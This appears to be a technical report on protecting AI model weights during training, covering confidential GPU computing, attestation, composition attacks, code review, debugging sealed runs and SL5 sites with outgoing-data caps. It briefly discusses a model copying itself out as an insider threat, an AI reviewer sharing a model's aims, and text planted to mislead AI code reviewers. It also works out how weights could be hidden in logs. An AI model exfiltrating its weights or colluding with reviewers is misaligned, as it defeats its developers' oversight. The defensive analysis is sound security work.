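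NVIDIA trusted the switches in its Hopper generation but not in Blackwell. For Rubin it advertises both encrypted links between GPUs and SHARP, which has the switches add up data from the GPUs. Both can work on the same traffic only if the switches can decrypt it. A Rubin rack has 36 of these switch chips, so a run on 220 racks would add about 8,000 chips to the equipment that the owner has to trust. The owner could instead leave the switches untrusted and let the GPUs do the adding, which would increase traffic.

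### Products and announcements in late 2026

The main way to avoid the detour is TDISP, the standard for attaching devices to a TEE without a bounce buffer. A companion standard, IDE, encrypts the connection and detects changes to the data. The processor and the GPU must both support these standards, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*), so one older part can keep the whole server from using them.

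Removing the bounce buffer between processor and GPU isn't enough to restore GPUDirect RDMA, because the network card also has to join the sealed area. Asad and Grunseid expect the direct route to work again on a platform that supports TDISP for both the GPU and the card, but the hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for their B200 system. The card would then handle unencrypted gradients, so the owner would have to attest it and it would have to encrypt everything it sent.

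NVIDIA's ConnectX-9, the network card in Vera Rubin racks, has the parts needed to extend the seal across thousands of servers. It includes secure boot, attestation and hardware that encrypts traffic between GPUs using the IPsec and PSP protocols. The card can carry 200 GB per second for each GPU, about 20 times the speed of copies through the bounce buffer on B200. However, IPsec and PSP were built for internet-style networks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, operators can connect the racks with either Ethernet or InfiniBand, and those who choose InfiniBand may need another way to encrypt.

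Thiergart and colleagues prefer a design in which the owner has to trust less equipment. Data would arrive at the accelerator already encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it and encrypt it again before sending it out. Processors and network cards would handle only encrypted data. Blackwell doesn't do this because it relies on the processor's TEE to isolate its memory and check its code, so the owner has to trust every processor in the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the processor. They also warn that such features take years to develop, so an AI company has to ask for them while the chip maker is still designing the chip.

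Vera Rubin extends the sealed area from a server to a rack. NVIDIA encrypts the links among the rack's processors and GPUs, and uses TDISP and IDE for attached devices. NVIDIA's partners were due to start selling the racks in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA now says the rack is in full production.

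A rack in production may still lack software for some of its security features, as Blackwell did. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper covered a Blackwell mode with several GPUs in one protected machine, but that month NVIDIA still limited each protected machine to one GPU, a limit it called temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were training on eight GPUs.

| Part of a cluster-wide seal | Status | Evidence on training speed |
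|---|---|---|
| Eight Hopper GPUs in one sealed server | On sale, with unencrypted links between GPUs | Independent tests on one server |
| Eight Blackwell GPUs in one sealed server | In use by June 2026, with encrypted links | Independent tests on one server |
| TDISP for GPU and network card together | Not yet shipping for the B200 system tested in June 2026 | Asad and Grunseid expect it to restore the direct route |
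| Encryption in ConnectX-9 network cards | Part of the Rubin platform | NVIDIA claims near-native speed |
| A Rubin rack as one sealed area | Rack in production, according to NVIDIA | NVIDIA claims near-native speed |

The training tests by Asad and Grunseid and by Verma and Drean each used a single server, so they can't show how sealed training works across many. NVIDIA was working on confidential computing across several servers by mid-2026. A useful test would be to train one model on a few hundred sealed servers, with encryption between them, and measure the step time, the time to admit all the machines and the delay when one fails.

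Companies that train on Amazon's or Google's chips, as Anthropic does, can't simply adopt NVIDIA's design. According to Jang, Google's chips still lacked confidential computing in November 2025. AMD sells processors with a TEE that NVIDIA's GPUs can use, and it also makes its own accelerators. For training on those accelerators, AMD leaves it to the operator to protect network traffic, either by encrypting it at a lower level or by relying on a closed network.

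## Can training code be restricted so that it cannot copy the weights out?

Today's hardware can only partly prevent training code from copying the weights out. A company can require that only reviewed code touches the weights. Researchers have also shown, on a single accelerator running finished models, that the hardware can limit a program to an approved sequence of operations. They have not tested that check on a large training run, and training code changes far more often than serving code.

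A hardware security module (HSM) can protect a key because it accepts only a few commands, and its maker can examine each one. A training cluster has to run whatever program the engineers write, and that program has to read, update and save every weight. Each checkpoint it saves is a complete copy of the weights leaving the accelerators, so the program already contains code for exporting the model. A thief who can edit that code only has to change where the copy goes or which key encrypts it.

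### What attestation leaves open

Attestation shows which program a machine is running but not whether the program is safe, so a leaky program that a reviewer approved by mistake still passes. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025) therefore requires developers to check all outputs of code inside a TEE, such as logs and metrics, for leaks.

Training produces a lot of logs because engineers track the loss, gradient sizes and machine health. A program could hide weights in numbers that look like ordinary measurements. If each of Ling-1T's 2,016 GPUs logged 1 MB an hour, they would log a terabyte together in about three weeks.

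Attestation may not cover the training program. According to NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, the chain of measurements normally ends at the kernel, the core of the operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP includes the kernel only if the operator turns on an option. The training program sits on a disk that the hardware doesn't measure, so an intruder could alter it and the machine would still pass attestation. Designers can extend the chain to cover the program, but they have to build that part themselves.

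Even when the fingerprint covers the program, someone still has to decide whether the program leaks the weights. Software can help, but no tool can settle the question for every program, because Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general procedure for almost any question about what programs do. Reviewers can either accept some uncertainty or allow only programs simple enough to check. HSM makers take the second approach, and the proposals for training try to get closer to it.

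### Running only approved code

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires every system that needs direct access to protected weights to sit inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated zone of the company's network. Machines there run only programs on an approved list, and each program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it enters. Changing a single byte afterwards invalidates the signature, so an intruder can't edit an approved program undetected. The standard also bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so nobody can type in new code on the spot.

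The accelerators must also check the signature on their firmware and on every operator binary, a small program that does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. An intruder who controls the server's processor then can't run their own operations on the accelerators.

Researchers can still try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the company's isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many of these experiments, on confined machines with few privileges and no direct access to the weights. A team could test a new optimiser on a small model there and submit the code for full review only before using it on a protected model. This works less well when an experiment depends on the protected weights, as fine-tuning does, or when a result on a small model doesn't carry over to a large one.

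The company also has to decide when a model becomes protected. The standard covers models that pass capability thresholds the company sets, but a model passes a threshold at some unknown step during training. If the company moved the run into an enclave only at that point, the earlier checkpoints would remain outside, along with the code that had handled them. It would therefore have to protect from the start any run that might pass a threshold.

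Signing moves trust from whoever runs the code to whoever signs it. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected models or their keys, at least one of whom must hold the highest of five clearance levels. A company could apply this rule to signing new enclave code, though two honest reviewers can still miss a well-hidden leak.

### Harmless operations that leak together

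A server's processor controls an accelerator by sending it a long list of small operations. Someone who takes over the processor can reorder the list or add to it, and signatures on the individual operations don't prevent this. Training needs a signed operation that adds two blocks of numbers and another that sends a result out of the accelerator. The intruder can use the first to add zeros to a block of weights, which produces an identical block, and the second to send that copy out as if it were an ordinary result.

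Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes related attacks, in which a hostile processor adds an extra copy command to the list or declares that the model's output is at the memory address of the weights.

The SL5 Standard gives two possible defences. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, the company could merge many operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and verify that this kernel doesn't leak anything, alone or in combination with the other approved kernels. An intruder could then start a whole training step but couldn't pick out an addition in the middle of it and redirect the result.

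### Checking the order of operations

Dhar and colleagues built a version of the order check for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. They work at Huawei's research centre in Zurich and at ETH Zurich, so they could modify the accelerator's firmware. An AI company that buys its accelerators normally can't do this, because the accelerators accept only firmware signed by their maker.

Their design treats the server's processor, operating system and drivers as hostile. If one company owns both the model and the data, it works like this:

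1. The owner and the accelerator agree on a secret key. The accelerator proves its identity with a key that its maker embedded during manufacturing.
2. On a trusted machine, the owner encrypts the weights and the code of each operation. The owner also computes an authentication code over the operations in their proper order, which nobody can forge without the secret key.
3. The processor loads the encrypted files into the accelerator's memory and writes the list of tasks. Each task gives the address of the operation to run. The owner authenticates these addresses too.
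4. When the processor gives the command to start, the accelerator cuts off the processor's access to the model, the data and the task list.
5. The accelerator checks the addresses in the list, then decrypts the operations and checks their contents and order. It stops if anything is wrong.
6. It decrypts the weights only after all these checks have succeeded, and then runs the model.
7. It encrypts the result before letting the processor read that part of its memory.

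The firmware also blocks debugging commands, such as those that inspect memory or profile an operation.

Dhar and colleagues measured the slowdown only on inference, with models from 125 million to 13 billion weights and one request at a time. The smallest model, GPT-Neo, ran 16 per cent slower on a 50-token input but only 0.91 per cent slower on about 2,000 tokens. The Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, generally slowed by less than 0.1 per cent. The checks and the encryption take a roughly fixed amount of time, so the percentage slowdown shrinks as the computation gets longer. Their security analysis is informal and leaves out side channels.

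The falling overhead is encouraging for training, because a training step on a large model can take many seconds. Training also repeats the same operations thousands of times, so the owner could approve one sequence for ordinary steps and a few more for steps that also save a checkpoint or run a test. Recording a list of commands and replaying it, which Asad and Grunseid did to speed up confidential mode, would also help because it gives the accelerator a fixed list to check. The check fits poorly with PyTorch's interactive mode, in which the processor sends operations one by one, because the accelerator can't check an order it hasn't received in full.

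Checkpointing would need a new design. Ascend-CC never lets the processor copy the weights out, but a training accelerator has to release them at every checkpoint. The firmware could release them only in encrypted form, with a key that no training program can choose or read and that only attested machines can obtain. The weights would still be exported, but in the same way that an HSM backs up a key by encrypting it for another HSM. On the Ascend 910A, encryption runs on the accelerator's small processor cores at 1.6 to 6.1 GB per second, so encrypting its full 32 GB of memory would take 5 to 20 seconds, which is short compared with the 48 minutes between Ling-1T's checkpoints.

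The bigger gap is that a large training run needs many accelerators. Each one would have to verify that its peers are sealed and that they are following approved sequences. Otherwise, an intruder could redirect the data it sends to a machine that isn't following an approved sequence.

### Merging a whole training job into one program

One prototype came close to the merged approach, and it did run training. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers from Microsoft and the British chip maker Graphcore added a TEE to Graphcore's accelerator, the IPU. The additions took up less than 1 per cent of the chip.

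The IPU suits this approach because its compiler plans the whole job beforehand, including which core does what and when data moves, whereas a GPU receives commands from the processor while it runs. The compiler produces a self-contained program that loads the data, runs the training loop and writes out the finished weights. Once the program is running, the processor can't add or reorder operations, so it can't mount a composition attack. On a development board, standard neural network training jobs ran less than 5 per cent slower with the protection on.

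However, Vaswani and colleagues trust the training script from which the compiler makes the program. The compiler turns each checkpoint into an output stream containing all the weights, and the script controls when checkpoints are saved. If several organisations train a model together, each reviews the script, compiles it separately and checks that it gets the same program. This protects the weights from whoever operates the machines, but not from a leak in the script that nobody spots.

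The IPU prototype is also small by current standards. Each chip had about 900 MB of memory, less than a thousandth of what it takes to store a trillion one-byte weights. The prototype didn't encrypt the links between chips, though Vaswani and colleagues thought a later generation could.

On GPUs, engineers would have to do the merging themselves. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a company could do this without the chip maker's help, but its software would be more complicated. The merged program would also be harder to review than its parts, and changing any part of the training step would mean rebuilding and reverifying the whole unit. An order check keeps each operation small and readable, but the company needs a chip maker to put the check into the firmware.

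Neither approach is ready. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these checks are feasible for the workloads they expect, which include training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and inference. They also don't know whether accelerators with the required security features will be available in time.

### A training job with its code fixed in advance

A company can already seal a training job on NVIDIA's hardware if it settles all the code beforehand and accepts the current limits on checking individual operations. FLARE is NVIDIA's software for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model while each keeps its own data. Parts of the training run on the participants' machines, so the model's owner needs protection from the administrators of those machines.

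NVIDIA's design starts with a virtual machine image that contains the training program and its dependencies. Reviewers approve all of this code before the image is built. The image has no administrator account and no way to log in, and its firewall blocks every connection that isn't on a list. The disk holding the operating system stays encrypted until the machine passes attestation.

NVIDIA extends the chain of trust beyond the kernel by putting a small program called InitApp into the files that load with the kernel at start-up. The hardware measures those files, so a change to InitApp changes the fingerprint. InitApp obtains the disk key from a key service through attestation, as in sealed serving. The software then checks the GPU before starting the training job. The machines also check one another at intervals during the run.

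Participants start a job by submitting a predefined configuration and can't add code of their own. Only the project's administrator can download the finished model.

A frontier developer faces different attackers, so several of these choices would have to change. NVIDIA fully trusts the person who builds the image and the computer used to build it. A company worried about its own staff can't do that, but it could have several people build the image independently and compare the results, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for sealed serving. Letting the administrator download the model also gives one person a readable copy. To prevent export, the training system would have to encrypt the finished weights so that only a sealed serving system could decrypt them.

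Data can also leave the image through ordinary channels. FLARE writes its application logs to an unencrypted disk that the host can read, so that engineers can investigate connection problems, and the firewall can allow traffic to experiment-tracking services. A reviewer has to check that the approved code can't send weights through either channel. The host can also edit a folder of local settings, some of which affect how the job behaves, so the reviewer has to consider every setting the program would accept, not just those in the original file.

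The largest difference is how the two kinds of training treat changes. NVIDIA rules out any change to the code while a FLARE job runs, but engineers often want to change the code during a frontier run. Under FLARE's approach, each change would need a new image, a new fingerprint in the key service and a restart. A frontier run also needs thousands of servers to exchange gradients at every step, and its machines must be replaceable when they fail.

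### Reviewing code that changes every day

Public figures on how fast code changes cover whole companies, not just training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said in April that the company's models were writing or co-writing a similar share of its code.

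Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But the number of lines still matters for security review, because somebody has to read them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

The review workload depends on how much of the new code touches the weights. If 20 changes a day do, and two reviewers each spend an hour on every change, review takes 40 hours a day, or about six full-time people. If the number of changes grew eightfold, the company would need about 46 people, so many more people would be able to approve a leak.

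The obvious remedy is to keep the code inside the enclave small and let everything outside it change freely. Data preparation, charts and most experiments don't need the weights. Inside the enclave, engineers could adjust numbers such as the learning rate, within approved ranges, without changing any code. They couldn't change every setting this freely, because some, such as the loss function or the checkpoint location, can be used to leak weights.

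Even a small core sometimes has to change at inconvenient times. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. If each test had needed an hour of review and a new signature, a dozen tests would have taken at least 12 hours.

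AI can also do some of the reviewing. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Anthropic tested it on past incidents at claude.ai, its chat service, and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds, even though they were accidents. A spy who wants to copy weights out would try to make his change look harmless, and he could test it against a similar reviewer first. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers may write code meant to mislead AI reviewers.

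The model being sealed may also write part of the code that seals it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a type of insider, although their first version has no measures specific to that threat. If the same model, or a close relative, then reviews the code, it may miss the same flaws or share the same aims. A company could require human signatures on every change to the enclave's code, but people would then have to read all of that code themselves.

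## How can engineers debug a run they cannot look inside?

Engineers normally debug a training run by logging in to a machine, printing intermediate values and timing each operation. A sealed run allows little of this. Most failures don't require it, because software can find and replace a broken machine without showing anyone the weights. But sealing makes it harder to diagnose numerical errors and to do research that has to read the weights directly.

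### What goes wrong, and how often

Large runs break down several times a day, mostly because hardware fails, and each failure usually stops the whole run.

Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs, according to *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). Over two months, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by the paper's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. *opt 175b*, a page of notes on the project's published logbook, puts the job's uptime at 52 to 59 per cent. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 run stopped 419 times in 54 days, according to *Mycroft* (2025). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78 per cent of the stops to hardware.

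*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows two of the company's pretraining runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a Meta job, or about nine a day with eight GPUs in each server.

| Run | GPUs | Interruptions | Share of time spent training |
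|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 105 in two months | 52–59% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 175 in three months, including code changes | Up to 97% |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | 125 in one month, including code changes | Somewhat lower |
| Meta job in the 2026 report | About 32,000 | About 9 a day | 95–97% |

Interruptions per GPU fell roughly sixfold between OPT-175B and the 2026 job, but the number of GPUs grew 32-fold. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. For the same size, Lablup cites an estimate of 30 minutes, and scaling up the 32,000-GPU job's rate in proportion gives about 50 minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10, the cluster trains 44 per cent of the time.

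A machine can also keep working but run slowly, for example because a GPU overheats, and the other accelerators then wait for it at every exchange. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to measurements that *MCCL* (2026) cites. A run can also hang, which means it stops making progress without any error message. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 5,506 hangs and 442 slowdowns among the 778,135 training jobs on ByteDance's platform.

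Other faults damage the model itself. The loss should fall gradually, but it can suddenly jump and keep climbing. This happened more than once to OPT-175B, and the team recovered by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. A calculation with no valid answer, such as zero divided by zero, gives NaN ("not a number"). Anything added to NaN is also NaN, so a single NaN in an all-reduce reaches every accelerator in the exchange.

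The hardest faults to find are silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of Llama 3's training interruptions to them, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, about 5 per cent of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days.

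### Tracing an invalid number to one machine

ByteDance has automated most of the search for a machine that produces NaNs. Wan and colleagues describe the order in which its software works:

1. A monitor sees a NaN in the loss and pauses the run.
2. Standard tests check each machine's GPUs and links. In ByteDance's experience NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds only 70 per cent of faults, so a machine that passes may still be bad.
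3. Every machine runs one training step of a small reference model, with preset weights and a fixed input. Healthy machines give the same answer down to the last bit, and the software removes any machine that doesn't.
4. If all the machines agree, the software restarts the run, in case the fault was temporary. If the run fails again, the software goes back to an earlier version of the training code.
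5. If that fails too, the software replays a shortened version of the job on small groups of machines.

Suppose a run uses 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first replay uses groups of four neighbours, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second replay groups every sixth machine together, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups. This method works when a single machine is at fault, which Wan and colleagues say is typical.

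Nobody has to see the weights during this search. The loss is one number, the reference model's weights are unrelated to the real model's, and the replays only need to report which group of machines failed. Identifying one machine out of 24 takes about five bits. But the search is slow. ByteDance's system took 71 minutes on average to resolve a NaN, compared with 93 seconds for a typical GPU error.

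One silent error at Meta would have been harder to trace in a sealed run. Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. They worked out which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Detecting the jump required reading the weights. In a sealed run, a program inside the seal could scan for such jumps and report only their location, which takes about 41 bits, but engineers would have to think of that check and get it approved before the fault occurred.

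### What sealing takes away

Confidential mode removes the tools that engineers use to see what a GPU is doing. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler still starts, but the part that records each GPU program turns itself off. NVIDIA designed it this way to keep the profiler from leaking protected memory. Confidential mode also restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers, because exact timings can act as a side channel, and software that relies on them sometimes gets negative durations. Engineers can still time whole steps with an ordinary clock and record the CPU's requests to the GPU. To time individual commands, Asad and Grunseid had to put the GPUs in a debug mode that itself slows the work. A sealed run would presumably have to refuse any GPU in that mode.

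Losing the profiler could slow training more than encryption does. ByteDance's engineers profiled and improved their code throughout the two runs, and by the end it used 1.25 and 1.58 times as much of the GPUs' computing power as the first version. A team that missed half of the smaller gain would lose about as much speed as Asad and Grunseid's training lost to encryption. The team could instead profile an unsealed cluster that trains a model with made-up weights. But Wan and colleagues warn that settings tuned in small tests often work poorly at full scale, so that cluster would have to be large and expensive.

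The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) bans interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave. Engineers usually debug by printing a value, looking at it and deciding what to print next. Under the ban, each new question needs another approved program. The rule as written has no exception for emergencies.

RAND also accepts that a sealed system may stay broken for longer. Under its SL5 benchmark, security ranks well above availability. For example, engineers may not connect outside devices to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production problem. If a 90-day run costs as much as GPT-4's, each idle day wastes nearly $900,000. A company that expects a determined state attack might accept a few such days, but it would have trouble accepting several for every silent error.

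### What engineers could use instead

Engineers can learn a lot from a few approved numbers per step. ByteDance's software flags a fivefold jump in the loss or the overall size of the gradients as a sign of trouble. Zhang and colleagues noticed that OPT-175B tended to diverge when the activations in its last layer grew sharply and when its loss scale, a multiplier that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero, collapsed. They used both numbers to choose which checkpoint to restart from. Statistics like these catch loss spikes, NaNs and general slowdowns, but they rarely show which machine is responsible.

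The approved statistics also let out very little data. A hundred four-byte numbers every 20 seconds, the length of a normal step in Meta's largest runs, come to 72 KB an hour. A program that hid weights in every bit of them would need about 1,600 years to send out a terabyte. If engineers want one number per step from each of 32,000 GPUs, the total rises to 23 MB an hour, or a terabyte in five years. The approved list also has to specify how each statistic is calculated, because an average over a single weight reveals that weight.

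Software inside the seal can find most faulty machines by itself. Every 5 to 20 seconds, Meta's tool collects records of which GPUs have joined each exchange. When a run hangs, the tool works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain back to the one holding up the rest. Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 hangs on purpose. The tool identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of them, and for the rest it gave a short list that included the right server. The test jobs used hundreds of GPUs, so the tool might do worse on the largest runs.

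The records take up to 1 MB per GPU, or 32 GB for a 32,000-GPU job. If the software sent that much out of the seal every 20 seconds, a thief could hide a terabyte of weights in the records in about ten minutes. If the analysis stays inside, only the faulty server's ID number has to leave, about 12 bits for 4,000 servers.

When a machine fails, ByteDance replaces the whole group that contains the fault before identifying the exact machine, often removing eight machines when only one or two are bad. This suits a sealed run well because engineers can test the removed machines however they like once those machines hold no keys or weights, though the spares need keys. After one hang, ByteDance's engineers spent several days on stress tests before they found that two of the six machines they had removed had defective GPU cores.

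Removing machines doesn't help when the training code is at fault, since every machine runs the same code. ByteDance then goes back to an older version, which resolved about 7 per cent of incidents in one run and 11 per cent in the other. A sealed run can do the same only while the older version is still on the approved list. Removing a machine that live checks had flagged, restarting, or going back to older code fixed about two thirds of failures across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. Only about 1 per cent needed the grouped replay.

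Engineers can debug small models outside the seal without exposing the protected weights, and little is lost if someone steals the small models' weights. However, these tests miss faults that appear only at full size. The OPT team dropped parts of its training data that caused gradient spikes in a model with 1.3 billion weights, but OPT-175B still diverged. Wan and colleagues also report code errors that small tests can't detect, and *LLM-PRISM* points out that the heavy load of a large run can bring out defects in chips that would pass the factory's stress tests.

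Replaying a step exactly can expose a chip that miscalculates. GPUs don't normally produce identical results when they repeat a step, partly because they may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Salpekar and colleagues got repeatable results by fixing the data for every step and turning off some faster versions of the arithmetic. They could then run the same steps on many servers and look for one whose checkpoint differed. Sealed servers could compare 256-bit fingerprints of their checkpoints, so no weights would have to leave the seal.

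This method misses intermittent errors. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find machines with such a fault. The method also can't find a mistake in the training recipe, because every server repeats it identically.

Emergency access by two people could catch almost any fault, because they could look anywhere, but it could also let them leak all the weights. Requiring a second person reduces that risk considerably. If each employee has a 2 per cent chance of being a leaker, which is Nevo's rough estimate, a group of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one leaker but only a 26 per cent chance of including two or more, and two leakers would still have to find each other. If the company picks each pair at random, the chance that both are leakers is 1 in 2,500.

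RAND's experts said that even well-defended companies often give a few people, for example in operations or the legal department, "break glass" access to all the relevant keys. RAND worries about this emergency access because it bypasses many other defences and some of these people know little about technology. Its SL5 benchmark therefore calls for keys that nobody can recover by another route, which rules out a spare key for emergencies. A company could still let two people start a wider set of pre-approved diagnostic programs, with a higher but fixed limit on their output. It would have to do so rarely, and not for every numerical problem, since these interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job about once every two days.

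### Research that has to read the weights

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and activations to work out how it produces its answers, partly to check whether it is safe. Summaries and automatic checks can't replace this work, because the researchers are studying the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues put interpretability work inside the Weight Enclave, under the same rules as training. A researcher would write an analysis program, have it tested and signed, run it and receive a summary. That is slow for exploratory work, in which researchers use each result to decide what program to write next.

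The standard suggests combining results inside the enclave before sending them out, which reduces the amount of data that has to leave. OPT-175B produces 12,288 activations per layer for every token, or about 25 KB at two bytes each. Under the 400 KB an hour that RAND suggests for one kind of server, a researcher could export one layer's activations for 16 tokens an hour. RAND's looser quota of 1 GB a month would allow about 40,000 tokens. Raw activations are also sensitive, since enough of them reveal the weights.

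Researchers could develop their methods on openly released models, or on the company's less capable ones, which the standard lets them use outside the enclave, then bring only the finished program inside. This works if the stronger model resembles the weaker ones. If it behaves in new ways, researchers will want to explore it directly, which the seal makes hardest for the models the company most wants to protect.

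### Why a served copy is easier to fix

An operator rarely has to look inside a served model to fix it. If one copy hangs or gives bad answers, the operator can load a new copy from the encrypted file, and the fault affects only that copy's users. In training, one machine's bad gradient goes into the sum that every other machine uses, and the next checkpoint saves the damage. Serving engineers also lose the profiler, but their code rarely changes, so they can tune it beforehand on a model that doesn't need protection.

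Meta has made training somewhat more like serving. Salpekar and colleagues divide a run into several copies of the model, each on thousands of GPUs. If a machine fails, only its copy stops, and that copy later fetches the current weights from the other copies' GPUs and rejoins. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise the share of time spent training from 44 to 80 per cent. Encryption shouldn't prevent this, since copying one GPU's share of the weights in encrypted form takes only seconds.

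The method works when a machine visibly fails, but a machine that silently miscalculates stays in the run and keeps adding errors to the shared gradients until somebody finds it.

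## Can the seal be drawn around the whole training site instead?

In principle it can, and this is easier for training than for serving because training has no public users who need a connection. A company that seals the whole site doesn't have to seal every chip as tightly, but it has to control everything that leaves, including disks and people.

### A building in place of a chip

A key made inside an HSM is safe partly because no earlier copy exists elsewhere. Trained weights can be protected the same way, because a training run starts from random numbers that are worthless to a thief and the weights become valuable only as training proceeds. If a company does the whole run inside a sealed site, no readable copy of the trained weights ever exists outside it. A company that moves a model into the site later has to find and destroy every earlier copy.

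A seal around the whole site also protects data that is hard to seal piece by piece. Old checkpoints, staging buffers and gradients passing through a switch can all reveal the weights, but they stay in the same building. A company that trusted the building completely could even turn confidential mode off and regain the GPU profiler and the direct network route between servers.

RAND accepts a version of this from SL3 upwards. Engineers may run any code on the weights and print unlimited output, as long as they work on an isolated network in a room that no storage device can enter or leave. RAND considers this promising for work that needs the most flexibility, though it costs more than restricted software interfaces and is harder to scale. At SL4, the protected area can be a single device or a whole data centre. In a data centre, the limits apply to all traffic with the outside, including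 the company's own offices.

A training site is harder to seal than an HSM, which accepts only a few commands, because a building has doors, cables and staff who come and go. The isolated room works only if people can't carry much out. They can take very little in their heads or on paper, but a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. RAND warns that it may become harder to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

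### The SL5 Standard's two layers

The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public plan for such a site. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, is a preliminary draft. Security staff from several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, contributed to it but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and leaves most others to later versions.

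The outer layer is the SL5 Network, where the company develops, trains and internally runs its models. It has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several buildings connected by encrypted lines, including a city office far from the data centre. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices made by different companies, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

All equipment on this network, including the computers that staff use to reach it, has to be in a "Red Zone". The rules for these zones come from the American standard for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices are banned, and nobody can log in from home.

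The inner layer consists of Weight Enclaves, which hold the systems that need direct access to protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability research take place there and use only approved code. Racks that process protected models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold in power, because a chip's electromagnetic emissions can reveal what it is computing.

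Each enclave occupies a single facility, and two enclaves may not have a direct network connection. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. This limit works even if nobody notices a theft, unlike an alarm, which helps only if somebody responds in time. Anything too large for the limited connection has to travel under guard on encrypted physical media, such as disks.

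The cap applies only to outgoing data, so terabytes of training data can come in. But the company has to hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it, because an attacker could plant text in it to sabotage the model or mislead an AI system that reviews code. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing screening is good enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

### How slow does the exit have to be?

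The standard doesn't set a figure for the cap. Companies would choose one to suit the size of their models and the attackers they expect, and Thiergart and colleagues list the right threshold as an open question. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests that all data leaving the protected area over continuous connections should total no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, and that hardware should enforce this, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB per second.

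Suppose a company allows a higher rate of 100 KB per second. A thief who used the whole connection would need ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to send out a terabyte. The table gives the times for other copies of the same trillion-weight model.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 KB per second | At RAND's SL4 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full checkpoint | 12 TB | 3.8 years | 240 years |
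| The weights alone, at one byte each | 1 TB | 116 days | 20 years |
| The weights compressed to a quarter | 250 GB | 29 days | 5 years |
| The weights compressed to a tenth | 100 GB | 12 days | 2 years |

The checkpoint figure is reassuring only if the thief can't strip out the optimiser state and round the weights before sending the file. A designer therefore has to start from the smallest copy that would still be useful to them.

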